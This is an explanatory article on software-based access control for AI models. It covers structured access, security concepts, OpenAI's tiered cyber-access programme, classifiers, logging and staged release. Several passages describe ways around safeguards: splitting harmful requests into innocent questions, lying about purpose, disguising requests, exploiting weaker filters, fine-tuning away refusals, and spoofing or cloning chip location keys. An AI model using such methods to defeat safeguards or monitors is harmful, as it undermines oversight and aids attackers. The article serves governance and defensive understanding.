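# Software-based access control for AI models as a governance mechanism

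## What software-based access control is, and how it differs from hardware and legal controls

Software-based access control is a way of governing AI models that uses software to enforce rules on who may use a model, for what, and in what form. For example, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls access when it requires people to log in, gives some customers answers it withholds from others, or closes an account. Governments and companies can also use hardware controls, which are functions inside the chips that run AI, and legal controls, which are rules backed by penalties. Software-based control has drawn interest because many of an advanced model's abilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, and a single rule for everybody suits such abilities badly.

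Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, illustrates the difficulty with the question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A student revising for an exam might ask a chatbot this question. So might a vaccine researcher choosing which part of a virus to target, or an attacker looking for changes that would let a virus evade the immune system. Since the wording and the correct answer are the same in each case, even sophisticated software cannot tell the three people apart from the text alone.

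A safety system that judges content alone can therefore err by refusing, which turns away students and researchers (Wybitul calls this over-refusal), or by answering, which also helps attackers (under-refusal). An attacker can exploit this by breaking a plainly harmful request, such as how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, into a series of innocent-looking questions like the one about surface proteins. Asking people why they want the answer does not help much, since an attacker can falsely claim to work on vaccines.

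Wybitul's remedy is to require evidence that a user cannot simply type into a prompt: an identity check, an institutional affiliation, or a government certificate. In his illustrative scheme for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification. A certified researcher can get an answer to those questions, while an attacker needs a real credential instead of a clever prompt. The drawback is that a student without a certificate gets no answer. Wybitul proposed the scheme but did not build or test it. A certificate also establishes only who someone is and what training they have had, not what they intend to do with the answer.

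### What there is to control

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run, copy and alter the model without the developer's permission.

A developer must first decide whether to keep the file of model weights private or publish it. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A vaccine laboratory goes through the provider's log-in every time it sends a question to a hosted model. Once a laboratory or an attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, either can use it without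 going through any check by the provider.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between a model as information and a model as a tool. A model's file is information that people can inspect, copy and share. It is also a tool when run on a suitable computer, where it can finish an essay or sort social media posts by political category. A provider can let people use the tool without giving them the information, which Shevlane compares to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

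Holding a model's weights matters a great deal because it allows fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Businesses fine-tune models to suit particular tasks, but fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its report on safeguards that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. Someone without the weights can use distillation, a more laborious method that involves collecting a great many of the model's answers and training a new model on them.

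Providers of hosted models commonly add classifiers, models that sort requests or answers into categories such as permitted and restricted. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, the simplest version is an ordinary language model instructed to say whether a passage of text contains harmful content. Developers also train dedicated classifiers, which cost less to run on large volumes of text. Classifiers catch some jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, for instance by rewording the request, splitting it into steps or placing it in a different context. But neither classifiers nor a model that resisted every jailbreak would settle the virology question because, as Wybitul points out, resisting jailbreaks is a separate problem from knowing who is asking.

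### Concepts from computer security

Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem when many people shared one computer. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) described it with a table he called the access matrix. Each row stands for a user or a running program, and each column stands for something that needs protection, such as a file. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that item, such as read it or write to it. For an AI model, the columns might be ordinary answers, restricted virology answers and the weights. The student's row would have "query" only under ordinary answers, while the certified researcher's row would have it under both kinds of answers. Every customer's cell would be empty under the weights.

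The same paper contains a precedent for that empty cell. Lampson wanted protection partly so that a customer could buy the use of a program that the customer "can only call, but not read". His example was a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) whose owner charges by the number of statements compiled. A hosted model priced by the volume of text works on the same principle.

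The matrix doesn't work if people can lie about which row they belong in. Lampson explained this with an idealised system in which programs communicate only by messages, and the system stamps each message with the sender's number, which the sender can't change. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. A chatbot that judges people by what they write has only the message and must guess who sent it, whereas an account tied to a verified identity identifies the sender, as the number does in Lampson's system.

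Lampson, in *Computer Security in the Real World*, a later paper, pictured the machinery as a guard standing between requests and the things they ask for. The guard relies on three mechanisms, which he called the gold standard because their names all begin with Au, the chemical symbol for gold:

- Authentication establishes who is making the request.
- Authorisation decides whether that person may have this particular thing.
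- Auditing keeps a record of the guard's decisions, so that somebody can later work out what happened and why.

People often confuse authentication with authorisation. A passport check can confirm a student's identity without giving the student permission to do anything. *Architecting a secure system*, notes from MIT PDOS, a computer systems group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes auditing as a way to help limit the damage when a host lets through requests it should have stopped, which happens often.

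*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines much of the remaining vocabulary. To revoke is to take away access that somebody previously had. A "prescript", a term that has not caught on, is a rule that a person must follow before getting access, which makes room for human judgement about whether the person needs it. An application form for restricted virology answers would be a prescript. The paper's principle of least privilege, quoted in full in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the harm from an accident or error. Under that principle, a vaccine researcher's certificate would give access to answers on surface proteins but not to help with breaking into computer networks.

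Lampson also observed that, in practice, letting the right people in gets more attention than keeping everyone else out, even though discussions of security dwell on keeping people out. Someone who cannot get their work done complains at once, while excess access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. Over-refusal is probably noticed sooner than under-refusal for the same reason, since the vaccine researcher who is wrongly refused writes to customer support, while an attacker who gets help has no reason to report it.

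### Use controls, and controls on modification and reproduction

Software-based access control is any arrangement in which software authenticates users or sorts their requests, and then grants, limits or revokes what a model will do for them, or keeps them from taking a copy of it. "Software-based" refers to how access decisions are enforced. A human reviewer may decide whether an applicant gets restricted answers, but a setting on a server blocks the applicants the reviewer rejects.

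Shevlane, writing at the University of Oxford, used the term "structured access" for giving users controlled use of a model's capabilities without handing over the model. He saw it as one case of a broader practice among owners of potentially harmful equipment. For example, laboratories that print DNA to order screen the orders to prevent anyone from using the service to make a weapon. In AI, he separated use controls from modification and reproduction controls, which is the division that best suits this subject.

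Use controls govern who uses a model and for what. Shevlane calls them software-level when they are part of the AI system and procedural when they are part of the process for getting access to it. A developer that does not want its language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data (a software-level control) or vet users and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis (a procedural one). In Shevlane's account, Google Cloud's image-recognition service had both kinds of control. It could recognise only the faces of a particular set of celebrities, and Google also limited who could use the feature. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, a language model it released through an API in 2020, were mostly procedural. The company treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), prohibited others (spam), and judged a middle group case by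 case (writing social media posts).

Shevlane's term "software-level" is narrower than "software-based". A vetting procedure is not software-level in his sense, but it is part of software-based access control as long as software keeps out the people who fail it. His category of use controls is broader than what some others would count, because it includes careful design of the whole model, down to its alignment with human values. The Frontier Model Forum puts refusal training and classifiers under separate headings and reserves "access control" for measures such as verifying users and sorting them into tiers. This classification is more useful for telling the three people in the virology example apart, since a refusal that applies to every user does not depend on who is asking. To see everything that an attacker with a copy of the weights could remove, Shevlane's classification is more useful.

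Modification and reproduction controls address that attacker by stopping users from altering or copying a model to escape its use controls. Shevlane imagines a developer who builds a system to a high standard of safety and then publishes its weights, code and training data. Users could retrain the model to learn a capability the developer had deliberately left out, or rerun the training without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Procedural controls would fail as well, because anyone with a copy could pass it on without them. If the weights of a hosted model leaked, the requirement for a biosafety certificate would bind only people who kept using the official service.

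The simplest software-based controls are keeping the weights and training code private and defending the servers against theft. A provider can also cap the number of queries per user, which slows distillation, and let customers fine-tune the model by submitting proposed changes for the provider to vet. For software that has to run on the user's own machine, as in a self-driving car that cannot rely on an internet connection, Shevlane lists other methods from the research literature. One, MimosaNet, adds weights that do not affect the model's performance unless someone alters them, in which case performance collapses. In another, developers train the model to work well only when the user supplies a secret key. Shevlane still considers access hard to control under local deployment and regards hosting by the provider as the natural setting for structured access, since the user then has no copy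 to tamper with.

Shevlane also does not count OpenAI's initial release of GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, as structured access, because anyone who downloaded the model could do anything with it. OpenAI released only smaller versions at first and held back the larger ones, which was a choice about which information to disclose.

### Software, hardware and law compared

The Frontier Model Forum gives a hypothetical example of a software control that is close to the virology case. A developer might let verified medical researchers working on vaccines use a version of its model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, while everyone else gets the ordinary version. The researchers are vetted users, which means people or organisations whose identity, and sometimes purpose, the provider has checked. A trusted access programme is a standing scheme that gives vetted users capabilities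 withheld from ordinary accounts.

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a monitoring, verification or enforcement function inside the chips or machines that run AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could report its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over an encrypted connection. The chip signs its reply with a unique private key, and the server checks the signature and times the reply. The server uses the delay to estimate how far away the chip is, and combining estimates from several servers gives a region where the chip probably is. An owner gains little by slowing the replies, because a regulator can assume that any chip it cannot locate is somewhere prohibited. But an owner who rents a fast private line can make a chip seem nearer to a server than it is. An owner who extracts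 the private key can copy it to a second chip, keep that chip in the permitted country and ship the first abroad. It is not yet known whether manufacturers can make chips that withstand such tampering.

A chip licence, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another licence. They stress that it is unrelated to the legal licence an exporter needs to ship the chip.

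Export licences are legal controls, and so are the terms under which a developer lets people use a model it has published. Legal controls work mainly through penalties. Lampson argued that most security outside computing works this way, with burglars weighing the gain against the punishment times the chance of getting caught, and locks serving mainly to deter casual intruders. Penalties deter less when violators are unlikely to be caught. The United States restricts exports of high-performance AI chips, but O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers have reached the restricted countries.

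| | Software | Hardware | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An account tier with pathogen answers for vetted medical researchers | A chip that reports its location | A licence limiting how people may use a model, or an export order |
| Who enforces | The provider of the model | A chip maker, regulator or licence issuer, acting through the chip | Government agencies and courts, or the owner of the model suing under its licence |
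| What it binds | Accounts and requests, and the weights while the provider keeps them | Chips and the computing they do | People and companies within reach of a jurisdiction |
| Before or after the harm | Before, if the check works; logs help afterwards | Before, if the chip can refuse to run; a location report by itself only informs | Mostly after, through penalties; permits and the fear of penalties also act beforehand |
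| How fast it can change | As fast as the provider can update its servers | New settings can be quick; a new mechanism waits for new chips | Slowly for statutes and regulations, faster for a single order |
| Whether the enforcer can withdraw access | Yes, by closing the account, though not answers already given | Yes, if the chip needs fresh licences to keep running; otherwise hardly | An agency can revoke a permit, but goods and files already delivered stay where they are |
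| What defeats it | Jailbreaks, false or borrowed credentials, stolen weights, a similar open-weight model | Physical tampering, extracted keys, chips without the mechanism | Smuggling, anonymity, a foreign jurisdiction, weak enforcement |

Most of the other rows in the table follow from what each control binds. A chip in a Boston data centre may report its location truthfully and still serve both the student and the attacker, because its location carries no information about the question or the person asking. Hardware controls suit decisions about which countries or companies may assemble a great deal of computing power. O'Gara and colleagues call chips a promising place to govern because only one party can hold a physical chip at a time, whereas anybody can duplicate data and algorithms. Software controls act on individual requests, so they alone among the three can let a model answer the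 researcher and refuse the attacker, but only where the provider still runs the model. Legal controls still apply when a person moves from one model to another, including a downloaded one, but enforcing them depends on somebody finding out what the person did.

In practice, software, hardware and legal controls overlap. A provider's terms of service are a legal contract, but closing the account of a user who breaches them is a software control. Requiring a secret key to run a model relies partly on hardware if the key is stored in a protected chip. Shevlane left legal methods out of his analysis but noted that developers could combine them with the methods he covered. He also pointed out that a government could require developers to control access, much as it forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. The Frontier Model Forum says its members typically use layered defence, which combines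 several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses.

### Names, and the separate matter of sandboxing

Software-based access control has no agreed name. "Structured access" is the most established term in academic work. The first version of Shevlane's paper, posted on 13 January 2022, used "structured capability access", shortened to "SCA", and the revised version of 11 April changed this to "structured access". Writing the earlier term in full avoids confusion, since readers could easily take "SCA" to stand for some form of "software-based access control". "Managed access" means much the same as structured access, and "trusted access" usually refers to programmes for vetted users. The industry uses the heading "access control mitigations".

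*Accessibility* is a recent addition to the list. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) distinguishes a capability boundary, which is the most capable and autonomous system that anyone should build or deploy, from an accessibility boundary, which sets how widely and on what conditions people may have each level of capability below that limit. Software-based access control is one way to enforce the accessibility boundary. It does not determine where the capability boundary should be, and vetting users carefully does not justify running a system beyond it.

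The Frontier Model Forum's "access control mitigations" also include sandboxing, which restricts the model rather than its users. A sandbox is a contained environment that limits which files the model can open, whether it can connect to the internet, and whether it needs a person's approval before it executes code. Lampson had distinguished between "exclude", a strategy that keeps the wrong people out, and "restrict", which lets them in but prevents them from doing damage, and he gave sandboxing as his example of the second. The difference is greater for AI, because a sandbox mainly guards against the model's own errors or unwanted behaviour and can be identical whether the user is a student, a researcher or an attacker. Engineers use the term "rate limit" for both kinds of control, since it can mean a cap on how often a model may call an outside service or on how often a customer may query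 the model.

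## How access to a hosted model is controlled, step by step

A provider that hosts a model can check a user before a request arrives, while the model handles it, and after the answer is sent. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does all three in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted users help with computer security that ordinary accounts don't get. The programme started as a pilot on 5 February 2026 and is now also called Daybreak Access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could lead to either a repair or a break-in.

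A test request in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for organisations joining the programme, is a useful example to follow through the system. The guide suggests that newly approved customers check whether their access works by asking the model for a working demonstration of an attack on CVE-2025-55182. This is the catalogue number of a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites, that lets an outsider run code on a server without logging in. A security analyst might want the demonstration to find out whether her company's servers are still exposed, while a criminal might want it to break into someone else's. If the customer's access works, the model may write a demonstration that runs only on the customer's own machine. If the model refuses, it may offer to write a defensive checking tool instead.

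### The account, the identity check and the tier

Suppose the analyst starts with an ordinary account. OpenAI learns little more than her email address and, if she subscribes, her payment details. At this stage it decides only whether to open the account. She can send her request immediately, but it will run under the standard safeguards for all customers.

To get more help, she has to prove her identity. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI required individual applicants to be at least 18, to hold a paid plan and to apply from a region the programme covers. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* gives a copy of a government-issued ID as an example of the proof the company may ask for. At this step, OpenAI decides whether the account belongs to a real, eligible adult, but an ID doesn't establish that she works in security.

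Organisations follow a separate process that starts with an intake form. Persona, an identity-verification firm, then contacts the company to check the business, a procedure known as Know Your Business, before OpenAI does its own checks on eligibility and suitability. When OpenAI verifies organisations that use its API, it expects the details they enter to match official records and the documents they submit. Common reasons for denial include expired, blurry and altered identity documents.

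OpenAI next decides how much access to give the applicant. It may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and the defensive work it plans to do. It uses judgement to weigh the applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* set out the aim of using clear, objective criteria and automating the process over time, so that the company would not choose arbitrarily among legitimate users. The November terms fall some way short of that aim. Approval is not automatic, a commercial contract does not guarantee it, and support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that asking for identification and a professional purpose will not prevent all misuse.

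OpenAI has added tiers as its models have become more capable. At first, individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer obstacles in security work, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. On 14 April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added higher tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were cybersecurity defenders. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could also help them examine compiled software for flaws and malware without the source code. Because the model was more permissive, OpenAI gave it first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

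OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August. Blue loosens the restrictions on general-purpose models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Red adds models trained specifically for security research, which includes building working attacks to confirm that a flaw is real. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception.

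A user's tier changes the treatment of some models and not others. These were OpenAI's terms at the end of November:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except inside an organisation approved for Red | Reduced refusals |
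| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

This resembles Lampson's access matrix, but with users as columns instead of rows. If an analyst with Blue approval switches from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, she goes back to standard safeguards, even though her own circumstances haven't changed.

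### Logging in, and protecting an approved account

An identity check ties an application to a person, but it doesn't stop someone who later steals the analyst's password from using her access. OpenAI deals with that risk separately by requiring individual members to turn on a stricter login setting, Advanced Account Security, and to use a hardware-backed passkey.

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys, a public one held by the service and a private one kept by the user. At each login, the service sends a new challenge, the user's device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature. The user therefore has no password to type into a fake website. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, says phishing emails cannot steal the physical key that OpenAI requires.

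OpenAI accepts only keys that keep the passkey on the device, where nobody can copy it, sync it or back it up. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. When the analyst registers her key, the key must also send signed information about which model of key it is, so that OpenAI can confirm it is a suitable type.

OpenAI introduced the requirement in stages. From 1 June 2026, individuals with access to the most powerful and permissive models had to switch on Advanced Account Security, according to Biometric Update's *Yubico touts proven security protection for OpenAI trusted access program*. The rule, including the hardware-backed passkey, took effect for all individual members on 1 September, as the key manufacturer Yubico announced that day in *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Existing members had until 1 October to comply, according to OpenAI's help pages. Biometric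 Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of access.

Organisations have different login rules because Advanced Account Security is not available for enterprise-managed accounts. An organisation with Red approval must require its staff to log in through single sign-on, the employer's own login system. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

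A security key protects an account for whoever registered the key, even an impostor who got past the identity check with a forged ID. It also doesn't stop the rightful owner from logging in and asking the model for help with a crime.

OpenAI's rules treat identity and account security as partly separate. A member can remain identity-verified while OpenAI suspends her access because her login settings no longer comply. If she loses her approval for that reason, she must correct the settings and verify her identity again, and she may still not regain access. A member who has lost her usual login methods can start recovery with a recovery key she saved earlier, but must then wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot skip these steps or reset her password, so a thief gains little by calling them and impersonating her.

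### From the request to the answer

When the analyst sends her request, the server must determine which safeguards apply. An API request includes the name of a model, a setting that names the Daybreak tier, and a secret key that belongs to one project within her organisation. An owner of the organisation's API account must already have enabled that tier for the project. Choosing Red in the setting does not give her access to a model that OpenAI has not approved for her.

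In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the analyst must also turn on the setting that reduces refusals, which is off by default even after she is approved. This applies the principle of least privilege, because she can turn the setting on for the React test and leave it off for the rest of her work.

The rate limit then determines whether the request goes ahead, based only on how much the account has sent recently. It therefore applies equally to the analyst and the criminal, but it can still slow down someone who is trying hundreds of rewordings to get past the other checks.

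An input classifier then sorts the request by its content. OpenAI's February announcement described automated monitors that look for suspicious cyber activity. Depending on the result, the system may let a request through, block it, slow it down or send it to a fallback model. The classifier may well flag the React request, because the analyst has asked for a working attack.

If the request gets through, the model may still decline because of its refusal training. Its only evidence that the analyst owns the servers is her own statement. Refusal training is also harder to adjust for one customer than a classifier is. A provider can switch off a classifier for an approved account, but refusal training is built into the model's weights, so providers usually change it by training another version of the model and giving only some users access. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built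 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI published a test in August that gives some idea of how much each layer contributes. It put requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer, to several models and measured how often they complied:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
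| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says Blue removed the system-level screening from GPT-5.6 Sol. That raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, while switching to a model with different training raised it to 95%. For openly worded requests like these, then, the refusal training accounted for nearly all the refusals. The screening may matter much more for disguised requests and for everyday defensive work, which OpenAI says it sometimes blocked. OpenAI designed and ran the test, and completing a request does not necessarily mean giving a correct or dangerous answer.

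There was still a gap between the tiers in the next generation of models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused all of them. This comparison shows less about the separate layers, because Astra normally keeps its standard safeguards under Blue.

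A provider can run another classifier on the model's output. It classifies the answer, sometimes together with the request, and the system then releases or blocks the answer. Output classifiers are particularly useful against jailbreaks because a criminal may disguise a request for attack code as a school exercise, but working attack code in the answer is harder to disguise.

A model used as an agent carries out a series of actions, such as running programs and probing servers, as well as producing text. An approved analyst may have permission to test one server but not to touch the one next to it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model of that name as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to company figures reported by ETV Bharat, the model avoided attacking services outside the approved scope in 99.93% of tests without special instructions, compared with 94.49%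 for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI also encourages Codex customers to use an automatic review that checks actions requiring extra permissions before they run. Like a sandbox, these measures restrict the model after the user has passed all the checks.

### Logs, review and suspension

After sending the answer, the provider can keep a record of the account, the request, the answer and any classifier result. A reviewer, human or automated, can then look for patterns that a single exchange would not reveal and decide whether to act on the account. For instance, the criminal in the React example may ask ten harmless-looking questions on ten different days without ever asking for a complete attack, the same tactic that Wybitul described for the virologist's question.

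Some customers don't let OpenAI keep such records. Under zero data retention, an arrangement for eligible API customers, OpenAI stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers once it has processed a request, and its staff cannot review them. Customers such as hospitals and banks may want this because of their duties of confidentiality, but it prevents OpenAI from seeing what an approved customer is doing with a permissive model. In April, OpenAI warned that access to its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on use under zero data retention. It had similar concerns about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about the user and the purpose.

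OpenAI has since tried to combine zero data retention with review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction separately. A newer system, Private Safety Processing, automatically compares related interactions. The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. An option still in development in August would instead keep it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content, for instance to appeal.

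The arrangement protects confidentiality but makes alerts harder to verify. OpenAI can act on an alert, but it cannot read the conversation to check the alert unless the customer agrees, and a customer who is misusing the model has no reason to agree. Under the November terms, Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which an organisation must arrange separately. Projects that use zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber generally must also use Private Safety Processing.

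OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers to pass their access on to clients or build it into a public product, because OpenAI would not have vetted the people making the requests. It does let approved partners build its cyber models into their own security products and services. Customers can also reach Daybreak through Amazon's cloud platform, but they still need OpenAI's approval.

The last step is suspension, which OpenAI can apply in degrees. It can block one request, or withdraw the analyst's Daybreak access while leaving her ordinary ChatGPT account and history intact. A provider can also close an account altogether. Providers can revoke access to correct their own mistakes, too. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the people affected, and told them to reapply under the current rules.

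### Selected organisations and risk levels for tools

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restricted access more narrowly for Project Glasswing in 2026. It admitted selected organisations to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, and did not offer the model to the public. An analyst at one of those organisations could put the React request to Mythos, but an equally skilled analyst elsewhere could not get access by proving her identity, because access depended mainly on her employer. A short list gives a provider fewer customers to vet and monitor, although it did not prevent all unauthorised use of Mythos.

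In its April announcement, OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed to admit as many legitimate defenders as it could verify. The two designs differ less in how they control the strongest abilities. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers, and individuals cannot apply for Red. In practice, OpenAI verifies many people for access to moderate abilities and selects a few organisations for access to the strongest ones.

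The January 2026 managed access framework from NTI|bio, the biosecurity programme of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, covers AI tools for biology and bases the checks on users on each tool's risk level. For instance, a developer might let anyone use a program that labels images of cells, but require proof of identity and affiliation for one that designs changes to a virus. Wybitul's scheme instead sorted the questions put to a single general-purpose chatbot, so it needs a classifier to recognise the risky ones. Grading a whole tool avoids that step if the tool has one narrow purpose, but it suits a general-purpose model less well, since the same model can both explain a textbook diagram and help with a dangerous protocol.

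### Staged release and the versions of GPT-6 Astra

Staged release means giving a model to successively larger groups of users and deciding before each step whether to continue. The provider of a hosted model can also pause, narrow or reverse a stage, which OpenAI could not do once it had published GPT-2's files.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into three stages. In the first, OpenAI trains and tests a model in sandboxes without live internet access. In the second, employees use the model for practical work, and in the third, people and organisations outside the company can use it. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decision. The review can also stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

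OpenAI made several of these decisions for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed the model's release after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI began releasing it to some organisations in early September. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), the company limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak.

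OpenAI uses the same model name for the public version and the version for approved testers, but the two have different safeguards. Standard safeguards apply when a member of the public asks Astra for the React demonstration, while an organisation with Red approval can turn on reduced refusals. In November OpenAI was working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to the Blue tier, which would be a further stage in the release of the same model. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber separately for security work and did not release it to the public.

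A later stage can be more restrictive than an earlier one. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI gave ordinary subscribers GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, the same level as GPT-6 Astra. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on riskier requests in response. It acknowledged that this limits some legitimate research, and that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for security tasks its rules allow.

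## The case for access control as the main safeguard against misuse

The case for making access control the main safeguard is that a provider can prevent more misuse, with less burden on legitimate users, by choosing who may use a model's risky abilities than by giving them to everybody or nobody. Shevlane argued for keeping the model on a server, and Wybitul argued for checking credentials there. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, added a reason to favour some users even if attackers eventually catch up.

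### Lending a model instead of publishing it

When Shevlane wrote, AI researchers who worried about misuse mostly debated which parts of their work to publish. He thought no such choice could solve the problem. Withholding works for facts, such as medical records or the number of warheads a country has, because the holder can release some and keep others. A trained model is more like the blueprint of a weapon, which lets people do both useful and harmful things. Shevlane argued that people either know too little to use the technology at all or know so much that nobody can restrain them, with no "sweet spot" where they can do only the useful things.

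Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that researchers at Microsoft built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive or biased, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. Users who found a substitute online could still run the full model and get the offensive replies. Shevlane allowed that people determined enough to look for the code might be more responsible on average. But that is a weak filter for an offensive chatbot, and if a model could help with viruses, the people most determined to use it may be the most dangerous.

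A provider that keeps its model on a server and gives users access to it doesn't have to choose between sharing too little and sharing too much, and users have no copy to pass on. The provider can see what users ask, change the rules or close accounts. For example, OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 prohibited targeted political advertising, and Shevlane noted in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that the company could enforce them by monitoring customers and cutting off violators. He connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are hard to reverse. Access control eases this problem because the provider can restrict the model's answers after release, for instance if it discovers that the model helps people make viruses more dangerous.

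Hosting also lets a provider approve a narrow use and check that it stays narrow. Shevlane describes a business that builds a mathematics chatbot on GPT-3 by adding sample exchanges to each prompt, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about politics. Since every prompt goes through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could in theory notice if the business turned the product into a general chatbot.

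One drawback of access control is that outsiders can't inspect the model freely. Shevlane suggested that researchers could send the developer an analysis program to run on the private model and receive only the results. Another drawback is that the developer gains power over everyone else. Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it, so governments or independent bodies should set the rules for access. He also doubted that free availability helps the weak, since an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance, however easy the software is to download. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on outside bodies that did not yet exist when he proposed them, and OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their own users in the programmes described above.

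Shevlane's argument also assumes that only the provider can supply the ability. Good security may keep a model's weights private for years, but it doesn't stop another developer from publishing a model that can do the same things. An attacker could then download that model, much as the DialoGPT user found the missing code online. The argument therefore weakens as other developers publish models with abilities that only hosted models used to have.

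### Matching answers to credentials

Keeping the weights gives the provider a place to check users, but doesn't settle what to check. Wybitul argues that the usual safeguards can't decide the virology question because none of them has reliable information about the person asking:

- Unlearning means training a finished model further to remove some of its knowledge. If it worked, it would take the answer about surface proteins away from the student, the vaccine researcher and the attacker alike. Often it only hides the knowledge, and it can damage other abilities.
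- Refusal training does let a model respond to circumstances, but only as the user describes them. An attacker can lie, or start with harmless questions and escalate over several messages.
- Content filters have the same weakness. Providers also tend to use filters less capable than the model they check, so as not to delay answers, and an attacker can exploit the gap with a disguised request that the model understands and the filter doesn't.

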